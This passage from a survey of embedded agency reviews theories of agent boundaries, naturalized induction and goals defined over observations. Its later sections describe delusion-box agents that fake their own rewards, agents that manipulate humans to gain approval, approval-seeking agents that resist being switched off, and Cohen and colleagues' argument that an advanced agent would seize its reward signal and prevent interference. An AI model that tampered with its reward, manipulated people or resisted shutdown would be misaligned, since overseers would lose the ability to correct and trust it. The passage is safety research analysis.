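Making the agent somewhat uncertain about its hardware doesn't reliably help either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would do other harmful things too. If that is its only reason for going left, it is making a mistake it will never discover. AIXI avoids this kind of reasoning because of its Cartesian boundary, and a theory of embedded agents would need another way to avoid it.

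### An agent made of bits

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) makes a much more radical proposal, which avoids the question of how the agent should reason about itself. It removes the boundary in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are in the environment, but a separate, unlimited machine runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its own next version, and the environment determines the actual next version. Under these conditions no agent can do well in every environment, because for any given agent there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 at every step and gives all other agents a reward of 1.

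In the second stage, the environment also runs the code. The agent is now a collection of bits that the environment computes along with everything else, and it gets only as much computing time as the environment provides. Orseau and Ring define the value of such an agent as

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ) ], summed over all possible πₜ

Here πₜ is the set of bits that make up the agent at step t, and the distribution ρ gives the probability of each possible next set of bits. The function u gives the sequence so far a score between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among all programs up to a chosen length. The agent may grow past that length after the first step.

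The formula contains no actions and no observations. Suppose u is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the agent survives. Orseau and Ring call this pattern the agent's "heart". One initial program keeps the heart intact with probability 0.9 at each step, and another does so with probability 0.99. If all steps count equally, their values are about 9 and 99 steps, so the second program is better. The formula gives it the same value whether it survives by watching for danger and moving away or just by having a thick shell.

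The anvil, the thermometer and the radiation now pose no problem in principle, since each is a process that changes bits. Orseau and Ring also avoid the puzzles of self-reference, because they rank programs only by their results. The best program may or may not reason about itself. In their view, the only real choice is the programmers' choice of π₁, and even the programmers are part of the environment.

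The theory is so general that it gives little guidance. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful as a theory of intelligence. Soares objects that someone has to supply ρ, which must already contain our beliefs about the world, so the formula does not explain how an embedded agent should form beliefs. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they know too little about ρ. They also concede that the model is arguably a step backwards for narrow AI, where an explicit loop of actions and observations makes an agent easier to analyse.

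The boundary may also disappear. After the first step, πₜ need not be anything one would call an agent. Orseau and Ring describe it as a window onto the part of the environment that u evaluates, and this window can cover the whole environment. The formula can therefore rank initial programs without identifying which later bits are observations or whose observations they are.

### Finding the observer

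An agent that starts with a complete description of the world has the opposite problem. A list of every particle and its motion does not indicate which particles produce the agent's percepts, so the agent needs a further rule that connects the physical description to what it observes. Rob Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky call such a rule a *bridge hypothesis* when the agent is uncertain about it. Bridge hypotheses are part of the problem of *naturalized induction*, which is how an agent should learn about a world that contains and computes it. Soares writes that a theory of naturalized induction would have to specify which possible worlds contain a given agent, how to score the agent's learning when the world can change its sensors and hardware, and how much prior weight each world should get.

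Suppose an agent's sensor reports "on", "off", "on", "off" and so on. Two hypotheses fit equally well:

| | Flashing lamp | Steady lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law | The lamp switches at every step | The lamp is always on |
| Bridge | The reading matches the lamp | The reading matches the lamp at odd steps and is reversed at even steps |
| Length of the law | 12 bits | 5 bits |
| Length of the bridge | 3 bits | 11 bits |
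| Total | 15 bits | 16 bits |

The lengths are invented, but they show why both parts must count. By total length, the flashing lamp gets twice the weight of the steady lamp. If the bridges' lengths were ignored, the steady lamp would get 128 times the weight of the flashing one. The agent could then even suppose that the world is a single stone and let the bridge list every reading. An agent that penalised bridges too heavily would make the opposite mistake and imagine a world that looks exactly like its own percepts.

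AIXI's programs also contain bridges, though unmarked. A program that simulates a physical world must also include instructions for extracting the percepts, and these may be longer than the laws of physics. This extra length has only a modest effect on pure prediction, since by Solomonoff's bound a 1,000-bit bridge adds at most about 350 to the expected sum of squared errors over all time.

Length can slow learning much more when an agent has to act than when it only has to predict. An agent that gets no hints may need about a million attempts to open a lock with a code of 20 binary digits, while a predictor that watches somebody enter the code has only 20 digits to learn.

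A description that starts from the agent's percepts also assigns too much probability to some strange events. Consider the rule "physics works normally until every camera pixel turns black, and then everything changes". If the exception takes 15 bits to specify, this rule starts with 1/32,768 of the weight of normal physics. Specifying an equivalent exception in physical terms, as a towel over this particular camera, would take far more bits, so that rule would get far less weight. An agent like AIXI may therefore overestimate the chance that everything will change when someone covers its camera.

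Giving the agent a fixed bridge would avoid the search for one, but designers don't know with certainty how physical states produce the agent's data, and the right bridge changes if the agent gets a new camera or processor. The bridge also matters for the anvil problem because, as Bensinger (2014) notes in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, a complete bridge for an agent that can die should specify which physical states yield no data at all. The agent has to get this part right in advance, since it cannot learn from its own death.

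### Can an agent manage without a bridge?

Bensinger gives qualified support to the idea that an agent with a complete physical understanding of itself should need no bridge, because its percepts are physical events like any others. Such an agent could stop believing in a fundamental divide between its data and the world. It would still need one process that delivers new data and another that holds beliefs, because it needs beliefs to form expectations from the data and new data to revise those beliefs. The two processes must also be connected for the agent to learn from its data.

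This argument shows that some connection is necessary, but the connection need not be a separate hypothesis that adds complexity. Bensinger knows of only one theory that might do without such a hypothesis, Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*. An updateless agent chooses in advance the complete policy that would have the best consequences across all the worlds it considers possible, then follows that policy without revising its beliefs as data arrive. Bensinger says he does not understand the theory well enough to judge whether it solves the problem.

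An updateless agent can in principle locate itself in the world by reasoning about its own program. If some part of the world depends on what that program outputs, the agent's choice has consequences there, so nobody has to specify in advance which computer runs the agent.

### Which programs does the universe run?

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel in 2021, turns this idea into a mathematical theory. Wyeth and Hutter class it among the more extreme departures from the AIXI framework. The agent has joint hypotheses about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. A procedure called the *bridge transform* then determines which programs the universe runs. The agent knows its own source code, so it can check whether the universe runs that code, and on which histories. If the universe runs the code on a history h, it contains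 an instance of the agent that has experienced h, so the hypothesis needs no separate rule to locate the sensors.

The transform relies on the agent being unsure what programs output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and the agent doesn't know which. In one universe, a lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. The lamp's state rules out one of the outputs, so this universe must be running the program. In another universe, the lamp is on whatever the output is. This universe's physical state is compatible with both outputs, so it doesn't require the program to run.

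With ordinary probabilities, the transform would count nearly every program as running, so the theory uses *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a belief can be a set of probability distributions with no weights assigned to them. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set. This also suits an agent that is smaller than its world, because a hypothesis can leave open the details that the agent cannot model.

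A serious objection to the theory is that it restricts what an agent can want. The agent's goal must satisfy a *monotonicity principle*, under which running additional programs can never make a universe worse. This requirement comes from the transform, which finds the programs that a universe must be running but never rules out others. If extra programs could make things worse, an agent that plans for the worst case would have to assume that every terrible program was running.

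Suppose an agent cares only about its experiences in a red room, which is painful, and a green room, which is pleasant. By the monotonicity principle, a universe that contains only the painful experience cannot be worse than an empty one, and adding the painful experience to a universe with the pleasant one cannot make it worse. The destruction of everything is therefore always the worst possible outcome. Many people would rather not exist than suffer without end, but the theory cannot straightforwardly represent that preference. Kosoy regards this as the strongest objection to the theory and says that every solution found so far requires accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

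## Can the boundary be found rather than chosen?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism locates an agent through the programs that the universe runs. Several simpler proposals start from how parts of the world influence each other. If everything that affects a region must pass through a thin layer around it, that layer might be a boundary a modeller could discover.

### Markov blankets

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable's probabilities depend directly only on its *parents*, the variables with arrows pointing to it, and the variable is called their *child*. The *Markov blanket* of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once their values are known, makes the rest of the network uninformative about it. These are the variable's parents, its children, and its children's other parents, called *co-parents*. Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988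 as an aid to calculation.

For example, suppose a heating controller has an outdoor thermometer and an override button:

- outdoor temperature → thermometer reading → controller's memory → heater → room temperature
- override button → heater
- outdoor temperature → room temperature

The blanket of the controller's memory consists of the thermometer reading, the heater and the button. Anyone who knows these learns nothing more about the memory from the outdoor or room temperature.

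The button belongs to the blanket because it is another possible explanation for the heater being on. Suppose the heater runs if the memory calls for heat or somebody presses the button. Given the thermometer reading, the memory calls for heat with probability 0.5, and somebody presses the button with probability 0.2. If the heater is running, the probability that the memory calls for heat is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. This falls to 0.5 if somebody has pressed the button and rises to 1 if nobody has.

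The neuroscientist Karl Friston treated the blanket as the boundary of a living thing. In his scheme, the memory is an *internal* variable, its parent (the thermometer reading) is *sensory*, its child (the heater) is *active*, and variables outside the blanket are *external*. These four kinds correspond closely to agent state, observation, action and world state.

Friston illustrated the scheme in 2013 with a simulated "primordial soup" of particles that attract and repel each other at short range. After the particles settled into a blob, he recorded which ones affected which others electrochemically. He labelled the eight most densely connected particles internal and traced their parents, children and co-parents. The resulting blanket surrounded the internal particles like a cell membrane.

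### A blanket in the model or in the world?

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object that this confuses a map with its territory. They call the original tool, a property of a diagram, a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket". In their view, a Friston blanket needs assumptions that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not supply. For instance, Friston decided how many of the soup's particles were internal and left the Newtonian forces out of the network. The blanket's ring shape is also unsurprising, since the forces act only at short range.

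A blanket exists only relative to a variable that the modeller has already picked as internal. If they pick the heater instead of the memory, the blanket becomes the memory, the button, the room temperature and the outdoor temperature.

Co-parents are a further problem. Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex, in which spinal neurons respond both to a doctor's hammer and to commands from the patient's brain. If the brain's command is classed as internal and the spinal neurons as active, the hammer is part of the patient's blanket because it is a co-parent of the command. The override button is also a co-parent. Friston's 2013 paper counts a blanket variable as sensory if it is a child of an external variable and as active otherwise. By this rule the button is active, because it has no parents in the network. If the modeller adds the variable "somebody feels cold" with an arrow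 to the button, the button becomes sensory, although nothing in the house has changed.

The boundary also depends on the model's level of detail. The hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. Each link added to the model becomes the new sensory variable and makes the previous one external. The data do not determine the right level of detail, because the standard methods select the simplest network that accounts for the measurements. For example, data from a brain scanner that cannot distinguish single neurons will not support a network of single neurons.

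Friston and his collaborators have since moved to a less literal reading, in which "sensory" and "active" describe only directions of influence and any variable can count as a measurement of another. They also define the blanket by the physical couplings in a system at steady state. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that a definition this broad would let electrons "observe" protons, so it may not explain much about minds.

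A stronger reply is that a missing arrow can be a fact about the world. The network has no arrow from the outdoor temperature to the controller's memory, and an engineer could test this by warming the thermometer on a cold day. This supports the claim that the thermometer separates the memory from the weather, but it doesn't show that the separation is unique, since a coarse network and a detailed one can both be correct and have different blankets. Andy Clark, who argued that Otto's notebook is part of Otto's mind, holds that a system can have several such boundaries at once and that they may shift over time.

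### Boundaries that leak

A perfect blanket is rare in practice. Radiation gets through a robot's casing, and heat from its calculations gets out. Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, therefore measures how much influence bypasses a proposed boundary. He divides the complete state of the world into four parts, which must cover everything without overlapping:

- the *viscera* V, the inside of a living system;
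- the *active boundary* A, the features of its boundary that the viscera mainly control;
- the *passive boundary* P, the features of its boundary that the environment mainly controls;
- the *environment* E, which is everything else.

Two quantities then describe the leaks at each step:

infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

exfiltration = I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is the mutual information between X and Y given Z. Infiltration is therefore the information the environment provides about the system's next condition beyond what the system and its boundary already provide. The modeller combines each measure's values across all steps, for instance by averaging. If both results are zero, all outward influence passes through A and all inward influence through P. Critch calls his boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket" because it allows small leaks and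 has separate channels for the two directions.

Suppose one bit of a robot's memory stays the same unless a burst of radiation flips it, which happens with probability 0.1 at each step. If nothing in the robot or its sensors indicates the burst, infiltration is 0.47 bits per step. If a sensor in P registers each burst as it happens, infiltration falls to zero, even though the radiation still flips the bit. The measure tracks influence that bypasses the boundary, not damage. In the Heating Up game, heat that reaches the box without being part of any action would count as exfiltration.

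Critch also requires the viscera and boundary to carry out together a decision process that maintains this arrangement. He represents the process by a rule that predicts the next V and A from the present V, A and P. Since the rule does not use E, it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. If the rule continues to describe the system well, the boundary has stayed mostly intact and the system's own choices have not destroyed it. The decisions need not be optimal, and Critch thinks that many organisms make decisions that are merely good enough.

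This condition also separates harmful crossings from harmless ones. When two single-celled paramecia exchange DNA, each opens its boundary. If each does so by its own decision rule, the exchange violates neither boundary.

Given a full description of the world and its probabilities, Critch's measures can score any proposed division. The scores depend on those probabilities, so in a world where radiation never occurs, an unshielded robot has the same infiltration as a shielded one. Low leakage also cannot be the only criterion, because a "system" that includes the entire world has nothing outside it to leak to.

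### An automaton on a grid

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, start from the physics of a simple world and work out when part of it behaves like an agent. Their worlds can simulate any algorithm and are *uniformly local*, meaning that every cell follows the same rule, which depends only on a finite number of nearby cells.

Conway's Game of Life is an example. Its world state is an infinite grid of cells, each either live or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. To predict a cell one step ahead, one needs to know the cell and those eight neighbours. To predict it two steps ahead, one also needs the neighbours' neighbours, because they determine what the neighbours will do:

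| Steps ahead | Surrounding cells needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 48 |
| 10 | 440 |

For k steps, the border contains (2k + 1)² − 1 cells.

An *embedded automaton* is a machine made of such cells. Some cells hold its input, some its internal state and some its output. One rule computes the output from the input and internal state, and another computes the next internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton's environment is a POMDP if, for some number of steps k, the border needed to predict the internal cells k steps ahead is exactly the set of input cells. The input is then the observation, the internal state is the agent state and the output is the action.

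The condition fails if a stray pattern can drift into the internal cells from a side that has no input cells, much as a power surge can wipe an agent's memory. The modeller can restore the condition by counting the cells on that side as inputs too. The pattern then becomes an observation, and the resulting loss of memory becomes part of the automaton's update rule.

However, local rules do not single out the agent. Every finite set of cells, including an empty patch of grid or half an automaton, has a border that determines what the set will do next. The theorem applies only after someone has specified which cells are the automaton.

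The result about capacity is more definite. An automaton with ten internal cells has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 internal states, so it cannot store the eleven bits needed to repeat every binary input eleven steps later. Every embedded automaton has a limit of this kind. The bounded agents discussed earlier had finitely many states by definition, whereas here the limit follows from being a finite part of a larger world.

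Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal that rewards an agent for making good use of limited capacity. They call it *interactivity*:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is again the length of the shortest program, and behaviour includes both inputs and outputs. The value is high if the agent's future behaviour is complex on its own but simple given its past. The maximum depends on the agent's capacity. In a practical version, the agent compares a learner's prediction errors with those of a frozen copy, and an agent that stops learning is never optimal. That conclusion is largely built into the goal, because a learner that has stopped changing makes the same errors as its frozen copy and scores zero.

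### Would it act differently in a different world?

The heater's controller and a stone can both have a Markov blanket, so a blanket alone does not show that something is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A stone blocking a pipe fails the test because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

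Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, and because of some ice it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. An experimenter can change either number and let the mouse learn from repeated trials:

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Chance of cheese if it chooses right |
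|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ice carries out its choice with probability 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that wants cheese goes right in the original situation and learns to go left in the other two. To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how it depends on the others. Here the mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds for the cheese. The experimenter finds that changing the slipperiness or the odds changes the decision rule. An algorithm then uses such results to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

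The answer depends on how much of a system's history the modeller includes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Likewise, a reinforcement learning policy that no longer changes usually fails, while the training process that produced it passes. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

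Whether the algorithm finds an agent also depends on the choice of variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. Essentially the same causal model of the mouse can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included.

Kenton and colleagues use the repeated trials to give a partial answer. A change to a mechanism lasts through all the trials, so the mouse can adapt to it, while a change to an ordinary variable affects a single trial after the mouse has finished learning. This gives the distinction between mechanisms and ordinary variables a physical meaning, but somebody still has to decide what counts as one trial. The distinction would be less clear for a mouse that learned within a single trial.

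### Many frames for one world

Scott Garrabrant's theory of *Cartesian frames* can be used to compare boundaries without first deciding which is right. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that maps each pair of an option and an environment to a world in W.

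Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a button or wait. Alice's frame is a two-by-two table:

| | Bob presses | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses** | Both press | Only Alice presses |
| **Alice waits** | Only Bob presses | Nobody presses |

The rows are Alice's options, and the columns are her possible environments. Swapping rows and columns gives Bob's frame, in which Alice is part of the environment. If Alice and Bob count as one team, the frame has four rows and one column, because the team decides everything. The frame for a bystander who can do nothing has one row and four columns. All four frames divide the same four worlds.

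The frames differ in what the agent can control. An agent *controls* a fact if it has one option that guarantees the fact is true and another that guarantees it is false, whatever the environment does. If the button works when anyone presses it, Alice can guarantee that it gets pressed, but she can't guarantee that it doesn't, because Bob might press it. So the team controls whether the button gets pressed, but Alice does not. In his summary of the theory, which uses a similar example, Rohin Shah notes that the level of description matters. If the worlds record only whether anyone pressed the button, Alice's and Bob's frames no longer show whether a third person could also press it.

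The theory also redefines observation. An agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option "do the first if the fact is true, and otherwise do the second". In the table, Alice cannot observe what Bob does. If she could see him first, she would have two more options, copying him and doing the opposite, and her frame would have four rows. The theory therefore derives what an agent observes from what its choices can depend on, without assuming a channel that delivers observations.

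*Externalising* a choice moves it from the agent to the environment. Externalising Bob's choice, for example, turns the team's frame into Alice's. A *morphism* from one frame to another is a pair of functions. One translates the first agent's options into the second's, and the other translates the second agent's environments into the first's. Given an option from the first frame and an environment from the second, translating either one must lead to the same world. Garrabrant and colleagues use a morphism to relate a driver with two possible routes to the same driver after she discovers a third. They also treat two frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns. If the worlds do not record which hand Alice used, pressing with her left hand and pressing with her right count as the same option.

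The theory does not identify agents. Shah shows this with a deliberately unnatural frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and he warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. Frames also assume the freedom to choose, so they do not apply directly to a world described by deterministic physical laws.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent depends on a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments about how to judge it. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each of these properties depends on a choice.

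Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Someone tapping the ground to find the kerb uses the stick almost as a fingertip, so it seems to belong to the person, but for someone inspecting it for cracks, it is an object in the world. Anna Harutyunyan has noted that we could plausibly draw the boundary either way. Abel and colleagues add that a learning program's boundary could include every layer of its neural network or only the last few. Citing Jiang's result, they conclude that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries and that important quantities depend on which one is chosen.

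Even if all this is true, agency may not be relative. A person and a person with a stick are different systems, so we should expect them to have different properties. Extending a table's leaf makes the table longer, but that doesn't make length a matter of perspective. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may be a special case because it selects which system to talk about, and they also base their conclusion on the other conditions.

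Those conditions concern a single system with a fixed boundary. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' admission that their test is relative to the chosen variables. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and any behaviour is optimal for a reward that is always zero, so some further principle has to rule out such trivial goals. Adaptation has a similar problem. A fixed rule that turns the heater on when it is cold responds to its input but never changes, so whether it adapts depends on which changes count. The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work.

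### Relative but not arbitrary

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which is a stronger claim than saying that a property depends on the frame. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. Nobody has to prefer either frame, but the speed in each is a fact, and a simple calculation converts one speed into the other. Boundaries sometimes allow similar conversions. In the filter example, the machine's average reward was the same under both boundaries, and its shortfall could be calculated for each.

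The comparison with physics is limited because there is no general rule for converting facts about agency from one frame to another. But even when two frames are both plausible, others can be worse. For example, one could draw a boundary around half a thermostat and a pebble on the Moon. The two halves of the thermostat would constantly affect each other across this boundary, and including the pebble in the agent would not improve any prediction.

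Abel and colleagues leave open which principles should guide the choice. They mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so helps us understand it. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, proposes a physical criterion. He measures how much goal-directed work a system does for each unit of information it irreversibly processes, and for each unit it preserves internally. He then defines the physically meaningful agent by the smallest boundary that maximises these efficiencies. However, the modeller must specify which work counts as goal-directed before calculating either efficiency, and a single boundary need not maximise both.

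The heating controller shows how far the criteria can diverge:

| Criterion | Boundary it favours | What the modeller still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Little leakage (Critch) | Around the controller, if the weather affects it only through the thermometer | The probabilities of different world histories |
| Adaptation (Kenton and colleagues) | Around the controller and its designers | The variables and the length of a trial |
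| Usefulness (Dennett) | Around the controller to predict tonight's heating, or around the manufacturer to predict next year's model | What to predict |
| Efficiency (Fagan) | Around the smallest system that delivers the most useful heat for the information it processes | Which heat counts as useful |

The leakage and adaptation criteria depend least on anyone's purposes, since experiments can reveal whether weather bypasses the thermometer or whether a change to the heater leads to a new design. They can therefore show that a proposed boundary is bad. But they favour different boundaries for the controller, because leakage concerns how influence reaches it and adaptation concerns why it behaves as it does. A technician looking for a fault needs the boundary that leakage favours, while an investigator asking why every controller of this model has the same fault needs the one that adaptation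 favours.

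## Should goals refer to observations or to the world?

When a modeller draws a boundary around an agent, the agent's goal can refer to what is outside the boundary, what is inside it, or the signals that cross it. The choice makes little visible difference until the agent finds a way to alter the signals, as with the sensor that reads "on" in a dark room.

### Four kinds of goal

In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger sort goals by what they refer to. They take a POMDP, remove the reward and add the agent's internal states. The resulting *Cartesian world model* contains world states, observations, agent states and actions, and four functions for the steps of the interaction loop, such as the decision rule that turns agent states into actions.

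The table gives one of their examples for each kind of goal, and a version for the agent with the light:

| What the goal is about | Example | Version for the light |
|---|---|---|
| World states | A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible | The light is on |
| Observations | A machine that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality | The sensor reports "on" |
| Agent states | A machine that cares only about inner peace | The agent believes that the light is on |
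| Actions | A machine that only wants to twitch | The agent presses the switch |

A goal can also concern one of the four functions, such as the agent's decision rule. An agent that wants a human to approve of its actions has a reason to manipulate the human. It has less reason to do so if it instead wants to follow whichever decision rule the human would most approve of, because a rule that openly manipulates people would get little approval. However, the human might still most approve of a rule that only looks safe.

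An agent's behaviour rarely reveals whether its goal refers to observations or to the world. Xu and Hubinger imagine Alice, who cares about the world and refuses to enter a perfect simulation. One could also describe her as caring only about her observations and intensely disliking seeing herself enter the simulator. Xu and Hubinger prefer the first description because it is simpler. Behaviour can occasionally rule out a kind of goal. For example, if the world consists of a single switch and an optimal agent flips it at every step, its goal cannot be about the switch's position alone.

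Every POMDP has an equivalent Cartesian world model, in which the agent states are belief states, Bayes' rule updates them, and the goal is the POMDP's discounted reward. The reverse conversion can fail because a POMDP agent bases its actions on infinitely many possible beliefs, while a Cartesian world model may give its agent only a few internal states. Xu and Hubinger call this basically a technicality, which a looser definition of equivalence might remove. A more useful difference is that a standard POMDP has no separate component for the agent's own state, so it cannot directly express a goal about that state, such as inner peace.

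They admit that the boundary is part of the model rather than physical reality, and that an agent that discovered this might come to regard itself as the whole universe, or count "become a different type of agent" among its actions. They also admit that far-sighted agents that value approval would resist being switched off, since they would collect no more approval while off. Finally, rewarding an agent in training for actions that people approve of does not determine whether it comes to value those actions or the situations in which people approve.

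Researchers call it *wireheading* when an agent manipulates its own reward or sensations. The term comes from an experiment in which rats neglected food to keep sending current into the pleasure centres of their brains. Xu and Hubinger think the concept is confused, because an agent that values observations and builds itself a virtual reality has achieved its goal. In their view, this is a failure only for the designer, who had a different goal in mind.

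### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave agents modelled on AIXI the means to rewrite what they observe. A *delusion box* stands between the world and the agent. The world produces a signal oᵉ, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

where d is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first, d leaves the signal unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in what they value and how they weight the future. All four have explored enough to think it likely that the box exists.

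The *reinforcement-learning agent* values reward, which is part of its percept. It programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it assigns probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P). The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5.

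The *goal-seeking agent* gains 1 only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. If it needs four steps to reach the goal and one step to fake the observations, it uses the box once P exceeds 1/8.

The *prediction-seeking agent* scores 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. It sometimes mispredicts the world, so it has the box produce a sequence it can predict perfectly, such as endless zeros.

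The *knowledge-seeking agent* seeks observations that eliminate as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It learns nothing from observations it has programmed itself, so it does not consistently use the box. This argument covers only a version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, but Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

The knowledge-seeking agent's goal is also defined on its history of actions and observations. A goal about observations therefore leads to self-deception only if the agent can produce the valued observations more easily than the world can. This is a problem for most useful tasks. If the task is to keep a light on, the observation "the sensor reports 'on'" is easy to fake, and an agent that seeks surprising observations instead will not keep the light on.

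A deluded agent may still act on the world. In a second version of the model, the environment can rewrite the agent's program. Once a reinforcement-learning agent has fixed its reward at 1, only a change to its program can threaten that reward. Ring and Orseau argue, for a simplified case, that the agent should then behave like one whose only goal is to preserve its program. It can also plan well, because it replaces only the reward and still receives other information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, by contrast, have to give up their information about the world to benefit from the box.

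*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent replace every later reward with a number of about 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by ordinary means.

### Grading what the agent sees

A reward on observations can go wrong even if nobody tampers with a sensor. Alex Turner, in *against rewards over observations*, imagines an ideal judge who considers each image from the agent's camera at length and rates how good it is. The judge cannot rate a black image without knowing what else is going on, or an image of people dying without knowing whether it is real. Many world states produce the same image, so they must all get the same rating. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a similar difficulty for human evaluators who see only part of what an agent does.

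The behavior a reward produces therefore depends on which actions are available in the environment. If an agent is rewarded for the number of blue pixels it observes, it may look for blue objects, or it may show itself a plain blue picture forever. Turner concludes that a reward function can be called aligned only relative to a given environment.

A rule that grades one reading at a time cannot express some goals, such as avoiding flicker. For example, one lamp stays on all night or off all night, with equal probability, while another flickers at random. Each lamp gives the reading "on" with probability 0.5 at every step, so any such rule gives both the same expected total. A designer who wants to penalize flicker has to grade at least two readings together.

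Turner assumes a far-sighted agent that can compute the best policy for its reward but cannot see the whole world state. He also assumes that the reward depends only on the latest observation or the last few. He expects the problem to ease if observations are rich. It disappears if the agent sees the complete state, at least in a deterministic world with finitely many states.

The obvious solution is to base rewards on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can work in principle whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The designer gives the reward only as long as the history is consistent with that policy. They concede that a designer who knew the policy could install it directly.

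Turner later marked the essay "No longer endorsed" because he no longer thinks that reward specifies a goal. He came to think that reward shapes an agent's internal computations during training, and that the trained agent need not pursue it. The mathematics of optimal policies still holds, including the example of the lamps, but it does not necessarily describe trained systems, because they may not compute the best policy for their reward.

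### A signal and what it stands for

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a more alarming conclusion, starting from an agent that has to infer its goal from its observations. If people send the agent a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something, it may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

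Cohen explains the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced so far:

- The reward is the number on the box.
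- The reward is the number the camera sees.

The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis. From then on, the agent does best by keeping a high number in front of the camera and making sure nobody can ever interfere.

An experiment can separate these hypotheses, unlike the lamp and counter programs, but the result always favours the one the designer didn't want. Labelling the paper as a mistake doesn't help much either. If people press a button to tell the agent that a reward doesn't count, the agent can hypothesize that the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button.

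The conclusion rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it values information.
3. It does not consider the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis from the start.
4. The test is cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward.
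6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker ones, including people, if winning is possible.

The third assumption can fail for a chess program. The hypothesis "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than "I am on a planet where a computer evaluates a chess game and sends me a signal", so the program would hardly consider the second one.

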